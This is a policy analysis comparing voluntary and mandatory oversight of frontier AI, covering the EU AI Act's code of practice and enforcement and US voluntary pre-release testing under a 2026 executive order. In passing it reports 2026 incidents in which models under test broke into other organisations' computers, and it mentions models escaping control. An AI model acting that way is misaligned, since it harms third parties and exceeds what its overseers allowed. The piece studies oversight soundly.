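# Voluntary and mandatory AI oversight: how the split between countries affects international coordination on frontier safety

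## What makes oversight voluntary or mandatory, and how one country's choice reaches another

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out increasingly long tasks without supervision. Governments worry that such models could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that developers could lose control of them. A model trained in one country has users in many others, so no government can deal with these dangers entirely at home. Several governments have tried to coordinate by testing models in comparable ways and warning one another when something goes wrong. Some proposals would also set common limits on what companies may train or release.

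Governments differ in how they oversee AI at home. Under a voluntary regime, oversight rests on promises or invitations, which a company may decline or drop without legal penalty. Under a mandatory regime, it rests on legal duties, and an authority can demand compliance and punish failure. Regulatory divergence means differences between jurisdictions in what the rules require, whom they cover or how much force they have. Such divergence may make international agreement harder in general, only for some kinds of agreement, or not at all. Testing this requires a closer look at what "voluntary" and "mandatory" mean.

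### Four questions behind two words

The terms "voluntary" and "mandatory" cover four separate questions: whether a company must act, whether it must show what it did, whether anyone outside can check, and what happens if it fails to comply. A regime can be strict on one of these and lax on another.

A bare pledge scores low on all four. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and the White House had collected pledges from American companies the year before. A company that signs such a pledge is bound only by its own promise. No authority can demand proof that it has complied, and a company that falls short risks little beyond embarrassment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that drew on over 100 experts, cites a study that found uneven fulfilment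 of earlier voluntary commitments.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. Usually, the company promises to tighten security and restrict deployment if testing shows that a model could give a novice real help with a chemical or biological weapon. The company sets these thresholds itself and can change them. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Outsiders can hold a company to its published framework, but publication doesn't give them the evidence to check compliance. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of compliance, partly because public information is scarce and nobody has standardised the audits.

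Under co-regulation, a law sets the duty, and a code drafted with industry sets out one accepted way to meet it. The EU AI Act works this way for general-purpose models. The Act is binding, but companies can choose whether to sign its code of practice, and those that refuse must still comply with the Act. An AI Office backs the code and can demand information, compel evaluations and impose fines, according to Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* (2024).

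A licence requires a company to wait for approval before it proceeds, whereas under a pledge, a framework or a code it may generally proceed unless somebody stops it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how notification could grow into licensing. Companies would first tell the government about a planned training run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as builders and operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually they would have to wait for approval. Regulators could also use independent tests to decide whether a model may be released. A company that refused to comply would face practical as well as legal penalties, since a government could keep it from amassing the advanced chips that a large training run needs.

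| Arrangement | Must the company act? | Must it show what it did? | Can anyone check? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | Only by its own promise | No | Nobody has a right to | Lost reputation |
| Published safety framework | Only by its own policy | It publishes the policy, and results as it sees fit | Outsiders can compare the text with visible conduct | Lost reputation |
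| Co-regulation | Yes, through the code or another adequate route | Yes, to the authority | The authority can demand information and evaluations | Orders and fines |
| Licence | Yes, before it may proceed | Yes, in advance | The regulator checks before approving | No permission to train or release |

Real regimes do not always fit one category. California requires developers to publish a safety framework, which makes a voluntary document compulsory but leaves much of its content to the company. A strict law can also be weakly enforced. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) quotes a 2021 complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland under the EU's data protection law remained unresolved. Several of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Verification seems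 to be a common weakness in AI oversight too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated most of the 24 countries it assessed as relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in verification and compliance. A government may therefore learn more from a pledge that gives outside testers real access than from a law that nobody enforces.

### What a company does when one market is strict

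Suppose a developer sells one model worldwide, and one large market adopts a strict safety law. The company earns a profit of R = 20 in that market, in arbitrary units of money, and meeting the law there costs s = 3. The company can leave the market and lose R. It can keep a separate version for that market, paying s plus the cost d = 5 of maintaining two versions. Or it can sell the compliant version everywhere, paying s plus an extra cost g for following the rules where no law requires it.

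| Option | Cost | With g = 2 | With g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the market | R | 20 | 20 |
| Keep a separate version | s + d | 8 | 8 |
| Comply everywhere | s + g | 5 | 12 |

With g at 2 the company complies everywhere, and people in countries with no such law get a model that meets it. With g at 9 the company keeps two versions, and the law changes nothing outside the market that passed it. Since s appears in both sums, the choice between a separate version and worldwide compliance depends only on whether d is larger than g. The burden s decides something else, namely whether the company stays at all: it leaves when s plus the smaller of d and g exceeds R. If the legislature tripled the burden to s = 9 while g stayed at 2, the company would pay 11 instead of 5 and would still comply everywhere. (In practice a harsher rule will often raise g as well, because the compliant product loses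 some of its appeal abroad.)

In Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis, the cost d comes from running two technical systems in parallel. The cost g includes staff and monitoring that grow with the number of customers, along with sales lost abroad if the compliant product is slower or less capable than its rivals. However, g can be negative if foreign buyers take compliance as a mark of quality. Siegmann and Anderljung assume for simplicity that a product that satisfies EU rules breaks no other country's rules. If another country forbade what the strict market requires, a company could no longer sell the same compliant product everywhere. Fragmentation is the burden on a company of satisfying several countries' divergent rules for the same model, and it is worst when those rules directly conflict.

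### Training, release and the place of the activity

For a frontier model, d depends mostly on how early in production a rule forces a change. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for cases where compliance requires a change at a fundamental stage, such as the selection of training data. A developer that wanted to confine such a change to one market might have to train a second model. Belfield expected that, if trends held, the largest training runs would soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, and each run already took months and a large fraction of a company's computing power. Few companies would train a second model just to avoid a training rule in the rest of the world, so a company that follows such a rule for one market will tend to follow it for all of them.

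Late changes to a product are cheap to confine to one market. After the rules on driver assistance were revised in 2018, Tesla cut back Autopilot in the EU through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot needs only a change to the interface. Duties on release are an extreme case, because if a regulator blocks a model or asks for more tests before launch, the company can hold the model back in that country and sell it in the others. To comply everywhere, it would have to give up the model's revenue worldwide.

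A government can restrict a model's release at home without anyone else's agreement, but a safety risk remains because the model still exists and can be sold elsewhere or stolen. Pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, spreads to other countries more easily than a ban. The company pays for the tests once and can reuse the paperwork wherever it sells the same model. Other countries benefit from the tests, though they do not necessarily see the results.

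All of this assumes that the law applies to products sold in a market. Such a law reaches any company that wants customers there, wherever it trains its models. If the law instead applies to the place of training, companies have a reason to train somewhere else. Moving an activity to wherever the rules on it are lightest is called regulatory arbitrage. Siegmann and Anderljung expected something close to this if the EU regulated research and development directly. They thought research and talent would probably leave.

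### The Brussels effect

A Brussels effect occurs when companies apply the strictest large market's rules everywhere because separate versions cost more. The term comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU could export its regulations this way without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gave five conditions, all of which must hold. The market must be so large that companies cannot afford to stay away. The government must have the institutions and expertise to regulate it, and the political will to choose strict rules. The rules must target something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, who mostly stay where they are, rather than capital. Finally, production must be indivisible, meaning that the company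 prefers one uniform product to several.

In the terms of the worked example, a large market makes R high and indivisible production makes d exceed g. Bradford thinks indivisibility explains the most, and it need not be technical. A company may not want its other customers to know that it looks after Europeans better.

A Brussels effect can be de facto, where companies change what they do, or de jure, where foreign governments adopt similar laws. Governments sometimes do so because local companies that already comply lobby for such laws, and sometimes because a detailed text is easy to copy. Writing in 2022 about a draft of the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market. They forecast that a de facto effect was likely for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether compliance would require changes to the initial training.

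### Five claims about agreement between governments

Divergence could affect agreement between governments in at least five ways. Some would make agreement easier and others would make it harder, and each can be checked against actual cases.

Under a voluntary regime, no authority can compel companies to provide information and then share it abroad, which may make the government a poor partner when something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* found particularly evident gaps in incident reporting and in the exchange of risk information across borders. Both findings describe governments in general, so they do not show that voluntary oversight is the cause. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites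 the International Health Regulations, which impose mandatory alerts with deadlines, as one model, but suggests that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud providers and public agencies file in advance what they would do in given emergencies. To discourage empty promises, they might post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act. A forfeited bond is a penalty, so the proposal borrows a good deal from mandatory oversight.

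The claim about commitment is that a government without a law cannot bind its companies. It can sign an agreement to limit training runs, but it cannot stop a company that ignores the limit. Belfield's scheme therefore starts with national regulation, which an international agency would then harmonise and monitor. Countries without a certified regime would be unable to import the most advanced chips. Brookings similarly concluded that the voluntary code of conduct the G7 countries published in 2023 would need an enforcement mechanism, or a credible link to coming regulation, to change industry practice substantially. The claim matters less for agreements that don't require governments to bind companies, such as a promise to share their own test results. A government can also pass the necessary law after it signs.

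A government that regulates alone may worry that its companies will fall behind or move away, and so soften its rules and have less to bring to a negotiation. Bradford's theory predicts the reverse wherever the Brussels effect works, because foreign companies then bear the same costs and European firms have less to complain about. Where the effect does not reach, European exporters compete abroad with companies that do not bear those costs, and Bradford expects the EU to seek agreements in just those cases. The same worry could therefore lead a strict government to dilute its law or to press harder for a treaty.

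Strict rules may also spread through the market without a treaty. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, a summary of Bradford's argument, distinguishes this route from political agreement and from coercion by sanctions. Market spread is attractive when governments disagree because it does not require them to sign a treaty, though it may also remove a reason to sign one. It also does not give governments a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, even if a company sells the same tested model everywhere.

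The last claim is that the difference turns into a trade dispute. Bradford attributes the spread of European rules to market forces, but others see it as coercion. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from an American technology-policy think tank, endorses the criticism that the EU imposes its rules through conditions on market access and laws that reach beyond its borders, without democratic participation by the people affected or regard for local conditions. To the related charge of protectionism, Bradford replies that the main winners from European competition cases have usually been other American companies. This reply addresses the EU's motive, but a government whose companies bear the cost may retaliate regardless, and it has more cause to do so as European rules spread further.

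### The case for letting regimes differ

Governments also have reasons to keep their differences, at least for a while, because nobody yet knows which rules work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They judged it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements affect risk. If that is right, differing regimes are useful experiments. One country can try compulsory reporting while another relies on companies to invite state testers in, and each can copy what succeeds. A uniform rule would end the comparison and spread any mistakes it contained. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that if the European regime spreads widely, its design matters globally. Uniformity also costs money. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets*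 observes that the Brussels effect passes the costs of strict European standards on to consumers worldwide, most of whom had no vote on them.

The argument is good for details such as how to test a model or write a risk assessment. It is weaker for the gravest dangers, because a disaster under one country's failed experiment would also affect other countries. Mengesha makes the related point that nuclear safety and public health built their capacity to coordinate by learning from practice over decades, which may be undesirable or infeasible where harms are severe and responses must be quick. Also, if a developer follows the strictest law everywhere, countries without that law no longer serve as a comparison. Governments can learn from an experiment only if somebody records the results in terms that others can use. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplies a standard vocabulary for classifying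 nuclear incidents, and governments that wanted to learn from one another's AI rules would have to agree on something similar.

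## The European Union: binding duties and a voluntary code

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models appeared in July 2025, and the AI Act's duties on these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, so for a year companies were legally bound but could not be fined.

The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from the systems that companies build on it, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. The rules on frontier safety apply mainly to models. The amendments of 2026 postponed duties on systems but left most of the rules on models unchanged.

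### Which models the strictest rules cover

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The strictest duties apply to systemic-risk models, which *Article 51*, a page of the Commission's online edition of the Act, defines as those with "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold.

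Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before a training run begins. Dangerous capabilities show up only in testing. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains.

To contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, a company must show that the model's capabilities pose no such risk despite the compute used to train it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission must also keep a public list of systemic-risk models, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

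The Commission can also place a smaller model in the strict class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It weighs factors listed in an annex to the Act, such as the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the compute used (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). This power guards against dangerous models trained with too little compute to reach the threshold. Article 51 refers to a model's impact as well as its capabilities, so a less capable model with a very large reach might also qualify.

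The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP training-compute threshold without a new law, and is reviewing it. A higher threshold would exempt some models from the strictest duties, though the Commission could still designate individual models as subject to them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, found that the EU already covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

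### What developers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content used in training. Developers that release a model openly, under a free licence and with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

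Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise in the EU from the model's development, sale or use.
- They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
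- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* gives the text on evaluation and risk, and activeMind.legal gives the text on incidents. Article 55 does not set a maximum level of risk, and developers can release a model without prior approval, so the EU's rules fall well short of a licensing system.

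These duties benefit other countries unevenly. A developer that protects its model's parameters from theft protects everyone, because it cannot secure the same files for Europeans alone. Evaluation also benefits other countries if the company fixes the problems it finds in the model itself. Incident reports, however, go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities inside the EU, so a government in Canada or Japan learns about an incident only if somebody passes the report on.

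The Act allows the Commission to share this information with foreign regulators, but arranging to do so is slow. Under Article 53, the Act's confidentiality rules, which cover trade secrets, apply to the documents that companies hand over. The Commission can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only where a confidentiality arrangement is in place. A mandatory regime can therefore require information that a voluntary one could only request, but may still be unable to share it quickly.

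### What a signature on the code is worth

Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with industry and other groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the basic duties of all providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, covers the added duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in another way. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works out how to apply the code consistently.

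Signing the code brings a limited legal benefit. If a company follows a formal European technical standard, the law presumes that it complies with whatever duties the standard covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, confirms that the code carries no such presumption. A signatory may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that the company did not comply. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account.

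The code also creates no duties of its own. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's guide, quotes the code's description of itself as guidance that adds no new obligations. A company that breaks a promise in the code presumably breaks the law only if it also fails to meet a duty under the Act.

A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not define these means. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that a non-signer compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warns that non-signers may receive more requests for information. Companies that reject the code are therefore still assessed against it, and refusing to sign mostly means more work and less certainty about the result.

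Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter and must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code went beyond the Act, and has still not signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either. But the American signatories include most of the companies at the frontier, and all of them accept the chapter that matters most for catastrophic risk. They seem to have objected more strongly on copyright, at least in xAI's case.

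Much of the code's safety chapter overlaps with the pledges companies made at Seoul in 2024. CSIS compared the chapter with eight other texts, including American state bills and the Seoul commitments. All nine call for a safety framework, publication of that framework at least in redacted form, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. The EU has put a binding duty behind practices that companies had already promised to follow. This overlap may explain why so many companies signed the code, and it suggests that voluntary and mandatory regimes differ less in the practices they cover than in what happens when a company fails to follow them.

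### Outside evaluators

A developer has reasons to test its own model leniently, so outside evaluation is important. CSIS notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluation. Under the code's safety chapter, however, signatories commit to having both their own staff and qualified, independent external evaluators examine systemic-risk models.

There are two exceptions. The company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has gone through the full process. It can also do without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

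The first exception makes sense for minor updates, since a developer may release several versions of a model in a year. But the company itself makes the comparison, and it has an interest in finding the new model no worse than the old one. The second exception could matter more, because few organisations can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons, and those that can may be busy with a competitor's release. A signatory could therefore keep its promise and still put a model on the market that no outsider has examined. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, and the Commission included the subject in its first formal questions.

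### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models for the whole EU, while national authorities supervise most other AI products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Central enforcement avoids a backlog like the one that built up in Ireland under European data protection law. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

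The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discuss how a company assesses its risks. It had held these since 2025, and it wrote of its new powers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It reserves fines and orders for cases that the dialogues do not resolve.

The highest possible fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently and must hear its side before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a formal request for information,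 answering it misleadingly or refusing access to a model. Without these powers, the Commission would struggle to prove other breaches.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it gained the power to do so. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests dealt with model safety and security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues.

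Many news reports have not distinguished the companies that received copyright requests from those that received safety questions. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), for example, linked requests to more than thirty companies with the summer's safety incidents, in which models under test by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. If Mondaq's account is right, the figure of 30 refers to the copyright requests, and the number of developers that received safety questions is not public. The requests are therefore weaker evidence of the reach of frontier oversight than the headlines implied.

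The Commission did not at first name any recipients of its requests for information. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that by October it had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. A request for information comes before formal proceedings, so Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* went too far in calling this an investigation. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted that such a request does not establish a breach, and described the Commission as still reviewing the replies in October. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to a model still in testing.

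The Commission put further questions to both companies in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported no fine or finding of a breach by 24 November. Enforcement had begun less than four months earlier, so the absence of either means little. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so a model's release date affects what the Commission can demand.

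### Self-reporting and staff

In November 2026 three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures and evaluation results. It also calls on the EU to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

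The objection is largely right. A model usually enters the strict class because its developer reports the compute. The developer then runs or commissions the tests, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decides whether an event was serious enough to report. A careless company could make a mistake at any of these points without giving the AI Office reason to suspect it, and a formal request helps only if officials know what to ask for.

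The Commission replies that it will not depend on the companies' word alone. It is building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and it can also consult the 60 experts on the scientific panel. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. The legal tools look sufficient, since the Act gives officials the right to test a model and to fine a company that refuses. It is less clear whether they can use the right to test well, because the Commission was still working on the test environments in September 2026.

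Staffing also constrains the AI Office. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, and their work includes deepfakes and labelling as well as frontier models. Parliament and the member states evidently shared some of the critics' concern. They wrote into the Act that the AI Office must have adequate resources, and they asked the Commission for enough permanent staff with deep expertise. However, the resources clause does not change the EU's budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum.

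The same amendment increased the AI Office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. The office may also recover the costs of its work on a breach from the company responsible, but only after finding the breach, and it needs the specialists before then.

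### What the Omnibus delayed and what it left alone

The EU's institutions signed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026, less than a month before most of the Act was due to apply. It mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or as a safety component in regulated products. The rules for AI in sensitive areas moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028.

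The Omnibus left the frontier rules almost unchanged. It kept the 10^25 presumption, the basic duties and the scale of fines, and enforcement began on the planned date. But it removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, so the Commission can no longer use that route to give the code greater legal force. The code remains an accepted way to comply.

| Part of the Act | After the Omnibus |
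|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Four more months for systems already on the market |
| AI that generates intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | New ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose and systemic-risk models | Kept |
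| Enforcement against model providers | Began on 2 August 2026 as planned |

The two explanations offered for the delay are American pressure and European worry about competitiveness. The case for American pressure rests mostly on timing and public threats. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The Commission proposed the Omnibus three months later. If European officials did give way, they would have had little reason to admit it.

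The European explanation has more direct support. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission said consultations throughout 2025 had revealed problems with carrying out the Act. The Omnibus cites late technical standards, national authorities that did not yet exist and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Legislators write such passages to justify their decisions, so they are weak evidence of motive. But the standards really were late, and without them companies would have struggled to show that they met the requirements.

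Who benefited from the EU's changes is better evidence of the reasons for them than what anyone said. If Washington had mainly wanted to protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the obvious concession would have been to delay or weaken the chapter on general-purpose models. The EU did neither, and it gave the AI Office more control over products that those companies build on their own models. The relief went instead to makers and users of high-risk systems, to small and medium-sized firms, and to machinery manufacturers, whose products moved largely out of the Act and into a separate machinery law. These are mostly the concerns of European industry. American companies also sell high-risk software and gained from the delay for high-risk systems, so pressure from Washington may have helped, but it does not explain well who benefited.

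American pressure could still affect enforcement, where the Commission has wide discretion. The Commission could prolong a dialogue or leave a reply unanswered without amending anything, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was holding back or being patient. Fines on American technology companies have already irritated Trump. So far the Commission has not visibly held back. It fined Google a total of €890 million under a separate competition law for digital markets in July 2026, and sent its first requests under the AI Act the following month. It has not yet faced the harder test of fining an American frontier developer for a safety failure.

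## The United States government: review by invitation

Most of the leading frontier developers are American, but Congress has not passed an equivalent of the AI Act. The federal government oversees their models through testing agreements, an executive order, an unpublished review framework and a one-page accord with six companies. Developers can decline to take part in any of these without breaking the law.

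### From pledges to testing agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. That October President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it early in his second term and consistently resisted proposals that might slow AI development, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). In December 2025 he signed an order aimed at curbing state regulation of AI.

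The administration's position shifted in the spring of 2026, apparently because of one model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws in April that were unknown to the makers of major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners first so they could strengthen their defences. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach. OpenAI and Anthropic also have agreements, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

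The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the models for national security risks before their public release. A company that signs an agreement lets officials examine the model itself, not just a published safety framework. The agreements therefore provide stronger outside checking than anything in the 2023 pledges. However, they give officials less power to act on the results than the EU's rules do, because federal testers issue no licence that they could withhold if they object to what they find.

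### The executive order of June 2026

An early draft of the order would have made review mandatory, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware. Some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. By May, the draft made review voluntary. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington.

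*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a phone call that morning to Trump from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

He signed a revised version on 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If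 the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which it can choose together with the government. The partners would use early access to find and fix weaknesses, particularly in critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its partners, which may be well before public release. A developer that planned to give its partners a model on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September and start selling the model in November.

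The American test measures danger more directly than the EU's compute threshold, but a developer cannot calculate the result in advance, and the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". The test is also narrow, since a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify under the order's text.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order to build a licensing system, but the clause does not stop Congress from creating one or the government from using other laws. In the same month, the government issued an export-control order on two Anthropic models. The June order's binding instructions are addressed to the government itself. Agencies must strengthen their own networks, and the attorney general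 must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The May draft, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, already contained the no-licensing clause, so Sacks was objecting to what voluntary review might become. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the signed order cut the access period from 90 days to 30 (some industry officials had wanted 14) and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

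The shorter period makes the scheme easier to run. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If each had gone through a 90-day review, testers would have had about six models to examine at any one time, compared with about two under a 30-day review. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources for the 90-day review.

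CSIS expected the order to change little in practice because most major developers were already submitting models for testing. It read the order as mainly extending that practice to more federal agencies.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. A White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that they finished on time, and on 4 August staff presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The White House chose not to publish it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings.

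Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Several officials, rather than a single agency, conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A month later, one participant told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

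Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many governance proposals have neglected. But the restriction would last at most 30 days, near the end of development. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026 did so during testing, so a review of nearly finished models may come too late to prevent such incidents.

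The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The June order contains no such exemption. The case for early review is arguably stronger for open models, since a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The exemption helps smaller developers that would struggle with a federal review, but Nolan found that some of them feared it would hurt them, because customers might turn to closed models that the government had reviewed.

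The exemption also keeps the Chinese open models that worry Washington out of the framework, though formally including them might have changed little. The framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", a person familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers have no such motive.

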